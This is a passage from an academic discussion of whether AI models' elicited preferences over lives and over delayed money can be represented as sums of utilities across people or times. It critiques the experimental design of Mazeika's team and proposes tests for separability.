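Suppose a model maximises expected utility, and its utility for saving N lives is ln N. If 100 people are in danger, it can either save 11 for certain or take a gamble that is equally likely to save all 100 or only one, with those saved chosen at random. Saving 11 has a utility of ln 11, or 2.40, and the gamble has an expected utility of ½ ln 100 + ½ ln 1, or 2.30. So the model saves 11, although the gamble would raise everybody's chance of survival from 11 per cent to 50.5 per cent. The model satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms but violates ex ante Pareto, so Harsanyi's theorem gives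 no reason to expect its utility to be a sum over people.

Mazeika's team didn't test this case, and their data on lives can't show whether a model's ranking is strongly separable. Each outcome named a number of lives in one group, so the team never held one group's situation fixed while varying two others. They could do this with the distributions we used for the Gini function. If raising the third level from 4 to 20 reversed a model's preference, as it reversed the Gini ranking, one utility function could still predict both answers perfectly, but that function couldn't be a sum over people.

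Their experiment on time has the same gap. They offered models $1,000 now or some other amount after a delay of up to 60 months, and found that GPT-4o discounted the future hyperbolically, meaning that a payment after n months counts for 1/(1 + kn) as much as one today, for some constant k. Each extra month therefore matters less as the delay grows. Such weights conflict with Koopmans's stationarity but are compatible with a sum over times. But every option was a single payment, so the experiment couldn't test whether payments at different times affect one another's value. Researchers could test this by adding the same later payment to both options, as Loewenstein and Prelec did with the lobster dinner. If the model then changed its choice, that would rule out a sum over months, however well a single utility function fitted its answers.
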